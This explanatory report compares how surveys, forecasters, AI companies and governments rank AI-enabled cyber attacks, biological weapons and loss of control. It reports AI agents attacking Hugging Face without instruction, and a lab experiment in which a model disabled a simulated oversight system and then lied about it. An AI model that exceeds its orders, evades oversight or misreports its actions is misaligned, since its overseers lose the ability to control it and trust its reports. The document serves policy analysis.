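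AI is likely to encourage more theft and minor sabotage before it encourages an attack on a national power grid, because the threat of war can deter a government even when it is less likely to be blamed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a government 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that the government is blamed and loses 20 points as punishment. The expected gain is 5 and the expected loss is 6, so the government holds back. If AI raises the chance of success to 70 per cent and lowers the chance of blame to 20 per cent, the expected gain becomes 7 and the expected loss 4, so the government goes ahead. But if the punishment is a war that loses it 1,000 points, the expected loss is still 200, and it holds back.

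Speed could affect whether deterrence holds. If AI agents can prepare in days the kind of cyber attack that took Russia months, a government could time attacks to support an invasion. Attacking would then gain it more in cases where it has already accepted a war. Withers warns that operations at machine speed would also leave people less time to calm a crisis. A government that feared losing its own networks within minutes might strike first, or let its agents respond without human approval.

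Mistakes are a separate danger, because deterrence does nothing to prevent an attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and a military agent could exceed its orders in the same way. A group that only wanted access to a water system could break it by accident, and the victim would have little reason to believe that the damage was unintended. Governments could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. In November 2026 the US government quickly ruled out a connection between the outages, but a week later news emerged of a real cyber attack on an unclassified CIA system. Governments would have found it much harder to interpret the same failures calmly during a confrontation over Taiwan.

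The historical record is more reassuring. One of the 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Lohn examines is that such conflicts escalate within cyberspace but have not yet spread beyond it. That record comes almost entirely from operations in which people made the decisions, and from a period when few states could do serious damage. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. It also makes criminals and activists more capable. They have no territory or economy for a victim to threaten, and a government can work with them and deny its involvement.

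### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

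The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific commitment, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. None of these accounts mentions a limit on state hacking or on hidden access to infrastructure. Even a firm rule might change little in cyber operations, since a person could satisfy it by approving an attack once and leaving AI agents to carry out thousands of steps.

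An earlier agreement shows how hard a written limit would be to enforce. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement never covered spying for national security, which both countries want to continue.

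The incident channel is more promising because it does not require either side to give up anything. If an AI agent damaged a power station that its government had not meant to target, officials could use the channel to say so before the other side retaliated, though they would first have to admit to the intrusion.

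## How experts, laboratories and governments rank the threats

The American and Chinese governments have spoken more openly about keeping AI under human control than about limiting its use for hacking, perhaps only because neither wants to give up hacking. Surveys, safety tests and decisions to hold back a model better show which dangers people consider worst.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. Participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

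For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic harm, meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of infrastructure across several countries. Participants did this twice, once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable ones.

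| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |

The gap between the first two rows is far smaller than the margin of error. The last row is the closest match for loss of control, but "dangerous capabilities" also covers AI that deceives people or copies itself.

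The study can't show whether experts fear hacking more than biological weapons, because its category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both, along with chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons. An expert who feared an engineered pandemic and one who feared a national blackout would have given their points to the same category.

Splitting the category would not have solved the problem, because a cyber attack can count as catastrophic through financial losses alone if they reach $100 billion. The worst computer worm that Halstead and Righetti considered would do about that much damage, and so would a one-fifth rise in a single year's cybercrime. A biological attack would more likely qualify by killing a million people. One participant argued that AI-assisted cyber attacks already far exceeded the catastrophic level, but gave that level as $20 billion a year.

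The probabilities also look high. Experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because the risks are probably correlated. They also note that people who volunteer for these surveys may worry about AI more than other experts.

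All participants also picked the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their speciality. The most common choice was the weapons and cyberattacks category, but only 27 per cent picked it.

### Why the forecasts differ

Other forecasters have given numerical estimates for some of the same threats. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by GovAI, covers only biology and draws on forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The two studies asked such different questions that their answers make little sense without the questions.

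| Survey | Event | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | Five years to 2030 | 21% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | To the end of 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progresses slowly, 1% if it progresses rapidly |
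| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | A human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people | Each year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gains certain abilities |

The second row is the best evidence for ranking cyber above biological weapons by likelihood. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They ranked military systems next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower still. But an event needs only 50 deaths to count, so the question favours threats that cause frequent, moderate disasters. The question also doesn't distinguish between attacks by states and attacks by criminals.

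Financial damage doesn't count towards the third row, which would require about 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute did not publish a breakdown by cause, but a cyber attack would be unlikely to kill that many people.

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. The second panel gave a one-in-four chance that a major event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62 per cent, that implies about a 16 per cent chance by then from all AI dangers together. The Delphi panel gave 21 per cent to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths. This may be partly because the Delphi study also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and did not require the harm to come from a single event.

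The biology study comes closest to measuring uplift. The AI abilities it considers, which include matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, to 1.5 per cent. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that increase would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The chance of at least one such epidemic in three years would be about 4.4 per cent.

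The panel that considered catastrophes also forecast losses from cybercrime. Losses that victims reported to the FBI totalled nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters expected much of the increase to come from deception using fake videos and personalised messages, so these figures are a poor guide to state hacking.

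### How good the forecasters are

Superforecasters and experts often disagree about AI, and past results don't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people had made in 2022. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, but skill at such short-term questions may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.

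Forecasters have made opposite mistakes about cyber and biology. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the Cybench hacking test was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny. In biology, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices using AI would succeed in the Active Site laboratory trial.

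This could mean that surveys understate the cyber danger and overstate the biological one. But Cybench is a computer test and the trial involved physical work, so forecasters may instead underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effects. If so, they could also be overestimating how much an AI that scores well on hacking tests would help in attacks on defended networks.

Forecasts of loss of control depend heavily on when experts expect AI to become far more capable, and those expectations change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to outperform people at every task. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. The wording of a question can also change the answers substantially.

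### How strong the evidence is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the evidence for each threat, using work published before December 2025, but does not rank them. It found the most direct evidence for cyber attacks. State-linked groups were using AI in real operations, and AI was clearly good at finding software flaws. Nobody could establish how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection could also explain the rise.

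There was good evidence of what information models could provide about biological weapons, but much less of what people could do with it. Governments often classify information about state programmes. Chemical risks had received less testing. The evidence on loss of control came mostly from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false answers about what it had done. Models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

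Parts of this assessment are out of date. When the experts wrote it, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and models lacked the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption. By December 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and two companies had used AI to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The breach also gave researchers evidence from outside the laboratory about loss of control. The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. Newer models help people write better plans, but nobody has published a laboratory trial using them.

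The evidence would be strongest for cyber attacks even if all the threats were equally serious, because a computer intrusion leaves records and the victim often has a reason to report it. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack, or study a permanent loss of control after it happens.

### What companies hold back

AI companies set thresholds in their safety policies and take extra precautions when a model reaches one, or when they can't rule out that it has. The 2025 decisions in this table come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the later ones come from the companies' own announcements.

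| Model | Threat | Company's judgement | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out that it had reached the threshold | Released with stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 Thinking (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as "High" capability, as a precaution | Released with stronger safeguards |
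| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons | Set off an early warning | Released with further safeguards |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cyber attacks | Unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws | Selected organisations only |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Cyber attacks | First OpenAI model classed as "Critical" | Most advanced cyber abilities first for testers, then for more defenders |

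Biological and chemical weapons were the first to trigger stronger safeguards at all three companies, but hacking led to the restricted releases. The two dangers need different precautions, which may explain the difference better than a greater fear of hacking would. A filter can block most questions about making a virus more dangerous without affecting many customers. A filter that blocked all searches for software flaws would also stop defenders, so companies choose who gets the model instead. Cost may also have played a part, since Schneier suspected that Anthropic couldn't afford to offer Mythos Preview to everyone.

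The risk levels cannot be compared across threats, because they have no common scale of probability and harm. Nobody can tell whether "Critical" for cyber is worse than "High" for biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

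Stelling and colleagues also found that the policies concentrated on weapons and hacking, and that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". But they were judging written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks. Loss of control was the reason for these pauses, which probably cost more than any of the restrictions in the table.

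*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, gives cyber and biological risks almost equal weight. It notes that developers can no longer rule out "high" risk in either. It describes past cyber incidents and warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years".

### What governments test and restrict

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for skills relevant to all four threats. Besides testing hacking, biology and chemistry, it has measured whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Its American counterpart, CAISI, worked with it to assess Kimi K3's hacking ability. Such tests show which threats a government takes seriously, but not how it ranks them.

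The US government's strongest action against a released AI model was its June 2026 order cutting off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed a survey in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The order was not such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. It is also weak evidence of how the government ranks AI threats, because the government acted on a narrow finding about one way to bypass the safeguards.

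That month Amodei welcomed an executive order from President Trump as an incremental step towards a greater role for government in AI, and proposed going further. He wants qualified outside testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed up the other three risks.

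The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei compares this to how the US aviation regulator approves aircraft. A government agency could do the testing or license private organisations to do it. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

The proposal treats the four dangers equally, even though Amodei expects cyber, biology and loss of control to become serious in that order. Chemical weapons are not on the list. Anthropic would benefit if competitors had to run tests like the ones it already runs, although the proposal would also let the government block Anthropic's products.

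China's official call for human control of AI does not rank the dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, gives a fuller set of priorities. Its many Chinese contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, helped lead the work. The report does not represent any country's position.

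The contributors considered crime and other misuse, false information, and risks to critical systems the most pressing, because these already do considerable harm. They put loss of control in a separate group of catastrophic risks, and thought people did not yet understand the possible causes of these risks well enough. For dangers that might be irreversible, they recommended testing before release and keeping the ability to shut a system down. The Five Eyes agencies and Kratsios took a similar view, also emphasising what was already happening. But the World Internet Conference left out military uses of AI, which probably excludes much of what state hackers do.

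### Whether the rankings are independent

Several of these assessments share people and evidence. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a research organisation, led a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, co-wrote the comparison of company policies and the Delphi study, and contributed to the World Internet Conference's work. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the Delphi study and reviewed the international report. At least six of that report's writers are among the Delphi study's authors. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes agreement between the documents weaker confirmation than it appears.

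The number of experts in a survey can also mislead. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts provide about as much information as

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In the Delphi study, 84 participants had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If *r* were 0.2, an invented but modest figure, they would be worth about five independent experts. Showing people one another's answers can correct misunderstandings, but it probably also raises *r*.

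The evidence also overlaps, since the international report and the Singapore agenda both cite Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. That account is based on Anthropic's own records, and governments often can't check such accounts against their own evidence. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

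Cost affects which dangers companies and institutes measure. A tester could run Claude Opus 4.6 more than 20,000 times on one of the UK institute's simulated networks for the price of the Active Site trial, and a computer can score the results. Cyber tests therefore produce new results steadily, while much of the argument about biology still depends on a single trial from 2025.

Security agencies predictably rank cyber attacks first, because their job is to watch for them, so those are mostly what they see. A ranking is more informative when it goes against the interests of the person making it. Amodei ranked biology above cyber attacks, though he could have gained from promoting the cyber danger that his company had uncovered. Hubinger likewise warned about extinction while working at a company that builds AI.

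The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey provide the best independent support for ranking cyber attacks near the top by likelihood, since they have no government agency to defend and usually no security product to sell. They read much of the same news as everyone else, though, and they answered a month before the Hugging Face breach became known.
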